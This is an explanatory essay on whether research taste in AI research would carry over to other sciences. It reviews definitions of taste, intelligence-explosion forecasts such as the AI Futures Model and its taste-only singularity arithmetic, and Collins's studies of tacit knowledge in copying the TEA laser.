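# Research taste as a general skill, and whether expertise in each field limits the automation of research

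## What research taste, expertise and tacit knowledge mean

Research taste is the judgment researchers use when no rule tells them which problem to take up, which experiment to run, or what to conclude from the result. It matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems already write and run a great deal of experimental code, but a person or an AI still has to decide which experiments are worth the effort. Forecasters disagree about how much of an AI's research judgment, if learned in one field, would work in another.

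A field is an area of research with its own questions, methods and standards, such as virology or machine learning (computing in which programs learn from data). Transfer means applying a skill learned in one field to another. A skill is domain-general if it works across many fields without being relearned in each. Forecasters who think research taste transfers well expect other sciences to be automated soon after AI research. Their critics expect every field to require its own apprenticeship, much of it in things nobody has written down.

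### Choosing problems and choosing experiments

Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks (the systems behind most current AI), defined research taste narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems. In a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he divided good research into taste and technique. Taste there includes choosing how to approach a problem as well as which problem to work on. Technique is execution, which for a chemist means handling vials and pipettes and for a machine learning researcher means training models and programming well.

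Neel Nanda, who also studies the internals of neural networks, defines taste much more broadly in *My Research Process* (2025). He includes the intuition and judgment behind any open-ended decision in a project, such as whether an odd result deserves a closer look or whether a planned experiment will settle anything. He thinks talent helps, but that people learn most of their taste from experience of how research turns out. In his account, taste combines quick intuition, a conceptual understanding of the subject, a sense of which questions matter in the field, and enough conviction to keep going after setbacks. He warns that researchers tend to acquire this conviction long before their intuitions justify it.

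*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models against human experts, uses a similarly broad definition that includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. This definition suits the question of transfer better than Olah's narrow one, but it combines two abilities that need separate names. Problem choice is the ability to decide which questions or directions are worth pursuing. Experimental taste is the ability to design experiments and learn from them once a researcher has a problem. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, makes much the same distinction between strategic and tactical taste, which it compares to a climber's choice of mountain and choice of route.

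Olah's career is an example of problem choice. In the interview he compares researchers to investors. Some back ideas that everyone already thinks important, which is valuable if it brings a result forward by a week or a month. Others try to beat the market by working on something that most of the community undervalues. Olah bet that people could understand neural networks in detail if they put in enough effort. Most other researchers did not make that bet at the time. By the interview he had worked on the problem, among other things, for about eight years, and many of his early attempts had not worked well.

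Jaffe and Sherburn give an example of experimental taste. They gave experts a machine learning problem and a fixed budget of computing time, and asked for the best result within it. The strongest of these experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Training programs usually contain some randomness, so two runs of the same program end with different scores. If the scores of an unchanged program vary by two points, a new method that beats the old one by one point in a single run may be no better, and later experiments that build on it may be relying on a chance result.

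Researchers can also learn experimental taste faster than problem choice. According to Nanda, feedback on the design of an experiment often comes within minutes or days, whereas feedback on the choice of a problem can take months or years. Olah reckons that researchers get only a few real tests of their problem choice in a year, so many of his exercises offer substitutes that take less work. For example, a researcher can list ideas and ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, or wait until somebody else tries one of the ideas and compare the outcome with what they expected. The mentor's rating is less reliable than the result of a finished project, but a researcher can collect far more ratings.

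Sample efficiency, or how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is important when feedback is slow. A learner who needs thousands of examples will not get far in choosing problems if examples arrive three or four times a year. *TastyBench* lists as open questions how sample-efficient AI models are at learning taste, compared with people, and how closely taste in experiments correlates with skill at choosing problems. Until someone answers the second question, an AI's ability to design excellent experiments is only weak evidence that AI can choose the problems.

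### Expertise and tacit knowledge

Domain expertise is the facts, methods and practical experience particular to one field. Olah compares acquiring it to climbing a mountain. The most striking case is mathematics, where a student spends years working up through other people's ideas before reaching the point where research begins, and then adds a few results that make the mountain higher. He thinks part of the climb is unnecessary and comes from bad notation, poor explanations and ideas that nobody has finished thinking through. He calls this accumulated burden research debt. But he insists that taste needs expertise and that researchers cannot have it "in a vacuum". Besides theory, they need what he calls research intimacy, which comes from working on actual projects.

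Nanda goes further and counts deep knowledge of the field as part of taste. For his own specialty, he lists how language models pass information along internally, the main results so far, and the standard techniques and what each can reveal. This definition partly settles in advance whether taste transfers between fields, since knowledge of language models is unlikely to help a virologist choose a cell line. It leaves open how well a good researcher from elsewhere would judge a new field after learning its facts.

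Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous. Olah, for example, recommends pair programming, in which two people write code together at one screen, because it passes on a lot of know-how that is hard to communicate in other ways. When Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, some of them pointed out that AI training data lack many details of how to run a large training job across many machines, though they were unsure whether this would be a serious obstacle.

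How an AI could acquire unpublished knowledge depends on why it is unpublished. If researchers could describe what they do but haven't recorded it, lab notes, interviews or logs could supply it. If they cannot put it into words, the AI would have to learn it by doing research, as a trainee does. Companies also keep some knowledge secret. This knowledge may be well documented, in which case a company could give it to its own AI right away, but outsiders would still lack it.

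### What "general" can mean

Nanda's essay treats research taste as fairly general across the parts of a research project, but less so across fields. He defends his broad definition on the ground that good judgment is "a fairly general skill", so that improving at one part of it often helps with the rest. He also warns that research taste often translates poorly from other fields and sometimes brings counterproductive habits with it. A researcher may therefore get better at choosing problems by getting better at reading results, and still judge poorly in an unfamiliar field such as chemistry. Nanda's explanation of why improvement in one part helps the others also suggests this limit. He attributes it to better conceptual frameworks and domain knowledge, and domain knowledge is the least likely to carry over to a new field.

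Even when people speak only of different fields, "research taste is general" can mean any of these claims:

- (a) The same judgment works in every field.
- (b) The judgment differs by field, but one way of learning it works in all of them.
- (c) People or models that are good in one field tend to be good in others.

Claim (a) is the boldest, and it makes a fairly sharp prediction. An examiner could give a researcher or AI model with proven taste in machine learning the facts of virology, but no practice in it, and ask for a ranking of proposed experiments whose outcomes the examiner already knows. The judgment has carried over if the newcomer does about as well as experienced virologists, and it has not if the newcomer does no better than an intelligent person with the same briefing and no research record. Most real results will probably fall in between, so the useful figure is the share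 of the virologists' advantage over someone without a research record that the newcomer already has. A test that withholds the facts of the new field is a poor test of (a), since a failure might come from ignorance rather than poor judgment.

Another argument against (a) does not depend on researchers changing fields. *You can't skip exploration* (Sourbut, 2025), an essay on experimentation and AI, describes taste as a kind of capital that loses value as research moves on, especially fast in AI. Judgment based only on universal principles would not go out of date, so to the extent that Sourbut is right, some of what makes a good AI researcher in a given year is knowledge about AI in that year.

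Claim (b) would be supported if one learning procedure, whether a course of mentoring for people or a training method for AI models, produced good judgment in several unrelated fields, each time from that field's own examples. It would count against (b) if the procedure worked only where feedback is quick and cheap, or if it needed more examples than some fields can provide. Nanda's advice to predict each result before seeing it, and to work out afterwards why the prediction failed, is a candidate for such a procedure, and little in it depends on his specialty. Even if (b) is true, learning could be slow in some fields. A method that works everywhere may still need a hundred completed projects in each field, and a hundred projects in virology take longer than a hundred small experiments on a computer. Sourbut points out that AI has an advantage people lack, because copies of a system can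 share what they observe and so learn from one another's experience.

The natural test of (c) is to measure many people or many models in two fields and see whether those near the top in one are also near the top in the other. If the measurements are good, a correlation near zero would count against (c). A high correlation is easy to read too much into, because newer AI models tend to be better than older ones at most things, so their scores in two fields would rise together even if nothing learned in one field helped in the other. A correlation also shows only relative rank, so one model could beat every other model in both machine learning and virology while remaining far below human specialists in virology.

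So (b) and (c) can both hold while (a) fails. For example, the same study habits work for Finnish and Korean, and people who have learned one foreign language well are often good at learning others, but fluency in Finnish does not enable anyone to speak Korean. Sourbut's position is close to this. He holds that taste is specific to each field, though broad principles such as open-mindedness and planning for informative results carry over. He adds that people differ in their capacity to acquire taste, which makes taste look more general than it is. He grants that experts contribute outside their own areas, but almost always after gaining some depth of familiarity with the new area. He bases this on general experience and offers no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than the tests above would provide.

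### Why forecasts begin with AI research

Claims about transfer usually start from AI research, which Owen's interviewees described as six kinds of activity: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, and they thought creating hypotheses and analyzing results would be harder to automate. They said that choosing a direction takes relatively little of a researcher's time but strongly affects a project's productivity.

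Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D more finely, into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). Its six main categories, as listed in Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), are decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Problem choice belongs mostly to deciding, and experimental taste to designing and analyzing. Denain, Kwon and Ho, who compiled the list, call their ratings quite subjective. They tried to split tasks that involve taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, into finer parts because people seem to disagree about those tasks.

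Forecasters put AI research first because of what automating it could lead to, not because they think it is easy to automate. In a survey that Owen cites, AI researchers placed their own occupation among the harder ones to automate fully. An AI that could do AI research would help build better AI, which could then do the research better still. Many forecasters think this loop would speed up progress enormously, and they call the result an intelligence explosion. The loop depends on how much researchers learn from each experiment, because AI experiments need computing power and even the largest companies have a limited amount. Some forecasts, such as the AI Futures Model, a numerical model of AI progress, therefore account for growth in research taste.

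## The forecasting argument that research skill will carry over

If the feedback loop in AI research produced systems that were good only at AI research, it would matter much less to a virologist. Forecasters who expect the other sciences to follow soon after usually have an argument like this in mind, though they rarely write out every step:

1. AI systems automate AI research, including the taste it requires.
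2. The automated researchers improve the methods by which AI systems learn, and build training data for other fields.
3. The improved systems master those fields faster than people can.

### Which kind of transfer each premise requires

Premise 1 concerns a single field, so it could be true even if nothing learned in AI research worked anywhere else.

Premise 2 covers both better learning methods and building training data. Better learning methods help in other fields only if a method that works on AI research also works in a field like virology, which is close to claim (b), that one way of learning judgment works in every field. Building training data can require more, because whoever builds a training exercise has to decide which answers to reward. The builders can check a prediction about a finished virology experiment against the recorded result, but they have no recorded answer for an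 exercise that asks for a promising line of virology research. The automated researchers must then either get virologists to grade the proposals or rely on their own judgment, which they can trust only if claim (a), that the same judgment works in every field, is true.

Premise 3 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, which is the same as claim (a), an AI with excellent taste in AI research reads the virology literature and immediately chooses experiments as well as an experienced virologist. In the weak version, the AI has to learn from examples in virology, as a student does, but needs less time. Claim (b) is enough to support the weak version if virology can supply enough examples quickly. Evidence against (a) would therefore add a delay for each field without refuting the forecasters' argument. The length of the delay would depend on the AI's sample efficiency and on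 how fast the field produces results to learn from.

In his comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the group, explains how premise 1 could lead to premise 2. He finds most supposed limits of current AI unconvincing but takes two seriously: AI systems learn little while in use, and they need much more data than people do. He is not sure that either problem has to be solved before AI research speeds up, because companies could train AI systems on a far wider range of exercises, and copies of a system could pool what they learn at work. He expects advances on both problems soon after AI research speeds up.

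If Kokotajlo is right, the first AI to automate AI research could be a slow learner that succeeded because AI companies have so much data about AI research. It would then work on making AI learn faster, and its successors would learn virology. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that current systems need too many examples to learn a science with little data. But it depends on research into learning methods succeeding quickly, and Kokotajlo presents it as his intuition rather than an established result.

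Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that if an AI that had automated AI research had been through a training run of 10^28 operations, its training efficiency could rise about ten-thousandfold before it matched that of human learning. But this figure covers only computing, and an AI that trains on a ten-thousandth of the computing power may still need as many virology experiments as before.

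### Where forecasters argue for transfer and where they assume it

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* is one of the best-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. In his abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (*Situational Awareness*, 2024), he starts from trends in computing power and algorithms, each of which he puts at about half an order of magnitude a year. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can do, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a condensed version by another writer, gives his reply to people who doubt that AI will soon do every job, which is that it only has to do AI research. With as many as 100 million human-equivalent researchers, he thinks, AI could make a decade's progress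 in one year, an improvement of more than five orders of magnitude.

That reply protects premise 1 from many objections, since the loop can continue even if robots cannot pipette. But the workers in Aschenbrenner's loop are AGIs before it begins, so he has assumed most of the breadth that premise 3 is supposed to establish. Someone who expects the first automated AI researchers to be narrow would find little reason in this part of his argument to change their mind.

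In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines the AI he imagines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. He estimates that such an AI could bring about in five to ten years the progress in biology that people alone would make in 50 to 100, and he discusses what would hold it back, such as slow experiments and missing data. Because he assumes a broad AI from the start, he does not need to show that an AI that can do AI research would become broad. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise begins with AI that can substitute for human researchers, and argues that it would produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

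AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, comes closest to treating transfer as a step that takes time. Its authors predicted superhuman coding ability in 2027 and generally superintelligent AI in 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement that explains the second date, argue in some detail about a smaller kind of transfer, from coding to the rest of AI research. They begin with a superhuman coder, a more demanding relative of the automated coder, and estimate how long human researchers would need to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They consider four cases:

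| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Time for human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or very little | 15% | None |
| Skills that new training exercises could teach without more computing power | 25% | About 2 years |
| Skills that new exercises could teach, but with much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

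Kokotajlo and Lifland support the first case partly by arguing that skill may transfer between fields. Great engineers and great scientists may plan, and notice when they are stuck, in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know. If so, an AI coder that learned the facts would also be a scientist. The same could be true of a machine learning researcher and a virologist, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give the idea a share of only 15%, and coding and AI research are much closer to each other than either is to virology. In the second and third cases, they imagine exercises such as asking an AI whose training data stop six months ago to predict the most promising breakthroughs since. They admit that correct answers to such exercises are hard to get.

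They say much less about other fields when they set out their method. They write that their milestones focus on AI research, "though we think general capabilities will also be improving". The last step in their forecast runs from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to one vastly better at every cognitive task. They estimate that human researchers would need 95 years for this step, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. In their forecast it takes about five months, from November 2027 to April 2028, because they expect AI to be speeding up AI research 250-fold at the start of the step and 2,000-fold at the end. At 250 times human speed, 95 years of work takes four and a half months.

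So Kokotajlo and Lifland treat generality as a very large amount of software research that AI would do very fast. (The 95 years covers depth as well as breadth, because their final AI has to be far better than the best humans.) The speedup is therefore the more important assumption. It applies to algorithmic progress in AI, so if AI needs results from experiments on living cells to master some field, a 250-fold speedup won't produce those results 250 times sooner. Even within the forecast, the slow end of the interval is 500 years, which is how long a million years of research takes at 2,000 times human speed.

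In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University brought experts together to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that they disagreed about whether skill at AI research would carry over to other work. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI very good at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to fall far short unless somebody paid to gather data and adapt the AI to each new area. Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to sample efficiency and to how far a field depends on trial and error, with each experiment designed in light of the one before.

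Some forecasts don't address whether research skill will carry over to other fields. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a deliberately conservative forecast from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a median date of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99% of AI R&D. In most of its simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. This supports premise 1 with a simpler model. The author suspects the result will be extremely powerful AI, but his figures cover only AI research.

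### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Model replaced the calculations behind AI 2027. It simulates a leading AI project month by month, repeating the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Only some of these values are based on data, and the AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. The model mainly estimates how fast AI can do and accelerate AI software research, and it tracks progress through five milestones.

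| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff | Using 5% of the project's computing power, it is as productive alone as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Matches the best human AI researcher in taste and can fully automate AI software research | Using 1% of the computing power, it matches the taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the top researcher |
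| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the top researcher by twice the top researcher's lead over the median one | The same budgets as for a SAR |
| TED-AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Does the same jobs at that much higher level |

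In the December version, the project extrapolated the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, and guessed what length would correspond to an automated coder. Once there is an automated coder, computing power limits the number of experiments, so coding matters less and less and taste becomes the main source of further gains.

The model measures taste by the value of the experiments a researcher selects. Lifland's original median estimate was that a top researcher's choices are worth 3.7 times those of a median researcher at an AI company. A SAR therefore has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each further jump of the same size multiplies the value by 3.7 again, so a superintelligent AI researcher, two jumps above a SAR, has 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 51 times, the median researcher's taste. The model also caps taste, which lowers the highest values somewhat. Nobody has observed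 a researcher near that level, so extending the human pattern that far is a guess.

TED-AI is the first milestone that involves fields other than AI research. The model still measures progress toward it in median-to-top-human jumps, and the forecaster chooses how many jumps above SAR an AI needs to be a TED-AI. If the forecaster chooses two, TED-AI arrives at the same time as the superintelligent AI researcher. The calculation has no separate input for facts about a particular field, such as how many of virology's results are on record or how long its experiments take. The forecaster has to account for all such facts when choosing the number of jumps.

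The AI Futures Project describes the translation from AI research ability to general ability as "very rough". Still, the parameter rests on a sensible idea, that the better an AI is at AI research, the more easily it should be able to build an AI that can do other work. This idea is compatible with (b) and does not depend on (a). But the number of jumps would be hard for anyone to estimate from evidence, because no AI has made even the first.

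Forecasts also depend on the number of jumps. In Lifland's median simulation from December, ASI arrives about five years after an automated coder. Raising the number of jumps is one of the changes that can lengthen this gap to more than six and a half years, even if AI research is automated just as soon.

TED-AI's test differs from the definition. The system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, though not all at once. It only needs to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power. The system can start without knowledge of a field and train for it during the three months. This is a test of (b) with a time limit, and a system could pass it even if its taste in AI research were useless in every other job.

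The choice of jobs also makes the test easier to meet than the definition in the natural sciences. Laboratory bench work is not remote, so it does not count. Scientific research is a small share of the jobs that do count, so an AI that failed at all of it might still pass at 95%. A forecast date for TED-AI is therefore only a rough guide to when virology will be automated.

### The taste-only singularity

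How quickly the simulated project moves from SAR to the later milestones depends on two opposing effects. Better AI has better taste, so each experiment yields more. But good ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the second effect, each doubling of the speed of AI research takes less time than the one before, even without more computing power or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

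Some mathematics makes this precise. Software efficiency, S, is how much capability a project gets from a given amount of computing power. In the model:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as software improves. In Lifland's median case it is 0.315, so when software efficiency (S) doubles, the project needs 2^0.315, or about 1.24, times as much research effort to keep growing at the same rate. A second exponent, m, is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, which is the computing power of the training run multiplied by S. Its median value is 0.248, so when S doubles and computing power stays the same, taste rises by a factor of 2^0.248, or about 1.19.

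So each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 19% when holding the pace would take 24%. Growth slows down. To see by how much, let b be the length of one doubling of research speed divided by the length of the previous doubling. With only taste improving, research speed doubles when taste does, which takes 1/m doublings of S. Over that stretch the growth rate of S changes by a factor of 2^((m − β)/m), and the next doubling takes longer by the inverse of this factor:

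b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

Each doubling therefore takes about 20% longer than the last. If the first took a year, the next three would take roughly 14, 17 and 21 months. The calculations behind AI 2027 had implied a b of about 0.7. With that value, if the first doubling took a year, the next three would take 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, and the total for any number of doublings would never reach 40 months. Limits on software would stop the process before then, but many doublings could happen first.

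The threshold between these two futures is b = 1, where m equals β. Raising m by 27%, from 0.248 to 0.315, would bring the median case to that threshold. The forecasters' uncertainty about m is much larger than 27%, so b fell below the threshold in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and below 0.7 in 17%.

Forethought, by contrast, estimates about a 60% chance that software progress will accelerate after AI research is automated. Its median for the returns to research, r, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The AI Futures Project converts r to b with the formula b = 2^(1/r − 1), which gives about 0.89 for Forethought's median. Lifland's median b corresponds to an r of about 0.79. Forethought bases its estimate on how much more efficiently AI systems now reach the same performance, whereas the AI Futures Project tries to estimate taste itself.

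Estimating taste directly seems better in principle, but the evidence for it was thin in December. The project had no long series of measurements of AI research taste, so it estimated the rate at which taste improves from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of other metrics. This assumes that research taste will improve at a similar pace to those other skills. If taste is unusually hard to learn because feedback is so slow, m is too high, and the taste-only singularity is less likely than 38%.

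Kokotajlo's check of the model has a similar weakness. He looked up how good the simulated AI's taste was when it had sped up coding about tenfold, found it equal to that of a median AI company researcher, and judged this about right. This compares the model with his own expectations, which include a belief that coding and taste improve together.

### Estimates since December 2025

The forecasters have since shortened their timelines. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI, which would master virtually all cognitive tasks, about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo cites faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do, the revenue and popularity of coding agents, the accuracy of AI 2027 so far, and predictions by researchers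 at AI companies. None of these is evidence about AI's judgment in another science. The TED-AI dates moved mostly because coding had gone well, as one would expect if the forecasters assume that skill transfers between fields.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. It also began using two more methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles coding speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, although the forecasters chose the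 inputs for each and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecasts were too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. All the project's forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

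Two changes in the same update affect what happens after the automated coder, in opposite directions. Lifland raised his estimate of how steeply AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and of the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4, partly because of a forthcoming test of research taste by P-Zero Research. Halstead uses 2.69 and 4.35, and Kokotajlo uses 3 and about 4. By a rough calculation, Lifland's changes together raise m by 16%. If his December median for m, 0.248, was based on the old values, it rises to about 0.29, and b falls from 1.2 to about 1.07.

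However, the model now simulates the leading AI's training run. Earlier versions let software improvements take effect immediately, but a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from a better training method. This change makes the very fastest takeoffs less likely in the model. Any transfer to other fields that depends on better learning methods would also have to wait for these training runs.

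### What the model would give if transfer were weak

Weak transfer between fields would not change the dates for the automated coder and the SAR, because both depend only on progress in AI research. It would delay TED-AI and ASI by an amount that depends on b. Raising the number of jumps above SAR that TED-AI requires shows this dependence. The table gives the time from SAR to TED-AI if taste alone improves, each jump multiplies taste by 3.7, and the first doubling of research speed takes six months. The calculation leaves out the cap on taste and growth in computing power, which would shorten the slower cases.

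| Jumps above SAR needed for TED-AI | Time if b = 1.2 | Time if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 7.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 8 | 39 years | 1.7 years |

When b is 1.2, doubling the number of jumps from two to four triples the wait, but when b is 0.7, even quadrupling the number of jumps adds only about five months. The number of jumps therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects a taste-only singularity, because an AI that improves so explosively will soon make them all, but it is among the most important numbers in the model for a forecaster who expects b above 1.

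But most critics who call transfer weak mean that an AI must collect data or gain experience in each field, and that much of this takes a fixed amount of time. If nobody can run the necessary virology experiments in less than two years, better taste in AI research shortens the wait only as far as it reduces the number of experiments. Extra jumps are a poor description of such a delay, and the model has no other term for it. Adding two years to the right-hand column would more than double every figure in it, and the fast simulations, which extra jumps barely affect, would change the most proportionally.

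Halstead makes a small correction of this kind by hand. To allow for unknown sequential steps, he gives each simulation a 25% chance of requiring at least six months between the automated coder and TED-AI. Lifland lengthens his timelines to the automated coder partly because the model assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. He thinks data could slow progress more than this assumption implies, at least where AI companies cannot rely on synthetic data. His concern is about coding, where data are plentiful, and it applies more strongly to sciences where data are scarce.

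The delay would also affect when a system could pass the TED-AI test. The test allows only three months of preparation, so a system that needed a year of training data and practice for each new occupation would fail, even if it outperformed every human expert after that year. No system would pass until it could learn a typical job in less than three months, and AI companies could have fully automated their own research before then. Toner and colleagues expect such a lag if AI systems need large amounts of data or slow trial and error to work outside AI research, and they say it could give governments time to respond. They suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated, which would test premise 2 before anyone has to rely on it.

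Weak transfer would also undercut one reason the forecasters give for expecting a faster takeoff. In December the model gave Lifland a 43% chance that ASI would arrive within three years of the automated coder. He raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead shortens his slowest takeoffs for a similar reason. These effects depend on AI doing skilled work outside AI software, so if each field takes years to learn, Lifland has less reason to go above 43%.

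## The argument that each field must be learned in practice

Critics of these forecasts doubt that an AI could master a science by reading about it, however good its judgment in AI research. Their case draws on Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills such as riding a bicycle. Cyclists usually cannot say how they keep their balance, and may even believe a wrong explanation, but they ride just as well. Polanyi thought science depends on similar knowledge. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he held that the hunches and informed guesses behind a discovery cannot always be put into words. Research taste consists largely of such hunches. If he was right, an AI that had read everything virologists have written might still lack part of what guides them.

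The bicycle example is inconclusive, because a machine may learn from text what people learned some other way. Watching scientists try to learn something new from written accounts gives better evidence.

### Copying a laser from written accounts

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at more than about half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how other laboratories learned to make it. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members and those of the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain.

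Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Twice, researchers tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. Another British group made what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

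Secrecy explains some of this. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that received the equations found the machining impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory got its laser to work with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

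The length of one wire, by contrast, turned out to be crucial. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that a builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode too long, and the laser failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. The shorter wire had less inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), but a visitor could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked.

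Collins (2001) studied a similar case outside laser research, in which other scientists were slow to repeat a measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals. He traced at least part of the delay to their lack of tacit knowledge about how to make the measurement.

Collins admitted that the TEA laser suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so few scientists had picked up its tacit knowledge in training, and much of that knowledge was built into visible equipment. He did not claim that it was impossible to build the laser from publications. The builders lacked mainly technique rather than research taste, since they already knew what they wanted to make.

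Still, the electrodes show how not knowing a technique can lead to bad experimental choices. A researcher who wrongly thinks precision is critical will spend time and money on it. Collins estimated that a conversation with the right laboratory would have saved about six months and £2,000.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later decided that he had been treating three kinds of knowledge as one. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls them relational, somatic and collective. Relational knowledge goes unwritten for incidental reasons, such as somebody keeping a secret or not realizing what a newcomer needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. Somatic knowledge is what a person's body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group. Collins thinks people could in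 principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way at present to do so for collective knowledge.

An AI would probably have to acquire them in different ways.

| Kind | Text | Logs and recordings | Instruments and robots | Taking part in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Only what someone thought to write | Often enough | Often enough | Works, but seldom necessary |
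| Somatic | Very little | Some, from video | Yes, with practice | Only if it involves physical practice |
| Collective | What the field has settled | Some, from messages and recorded meetings | Very little | Probably necessary for the newest judgments |

Logs can capture relational knowledge even when nobody knows it matters. A photograph of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor above the electrode. An AI with photographs of many working and non-working lasers might have noticed the pattern before anyone thought of inductance. With only one photograph, it could not have told whether the capacitor's position mattered more than the colour of the bench.

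AI systems currently have access to little material of this kind. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg with published work at its tip. Lab notebooks, manuals and technical reports lie just under the water, and below them is what people know but have never recorded. Much of the published work is also hard to access. Only about 35% of the publications in one large index are open access, and publishers' known deals with AI companies bring the total to just under 50%. Scientists also rarely publish failed experiments, so an AI trained on articles learns mostly about what worked. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think that electronic notebooks and AI assistants could record many of these failures. They suggest training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then comparing the two to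 measure how much worse a model does without the failures.

Somatic knowledge is probably the least important kind for research taste. A robot that dispenses liquids doesn't need a technician's sense of touch, and Collins himself warns against basing an account of knowledge on how human bodies happen to work. But some scientific observation is a practical skill. Microscopists, for example, learn by handling samples to tell a real structure from a flaw in the preparation. An AI could learn this from correctly labelled images, or by preparing samples itself and seeing what changed.

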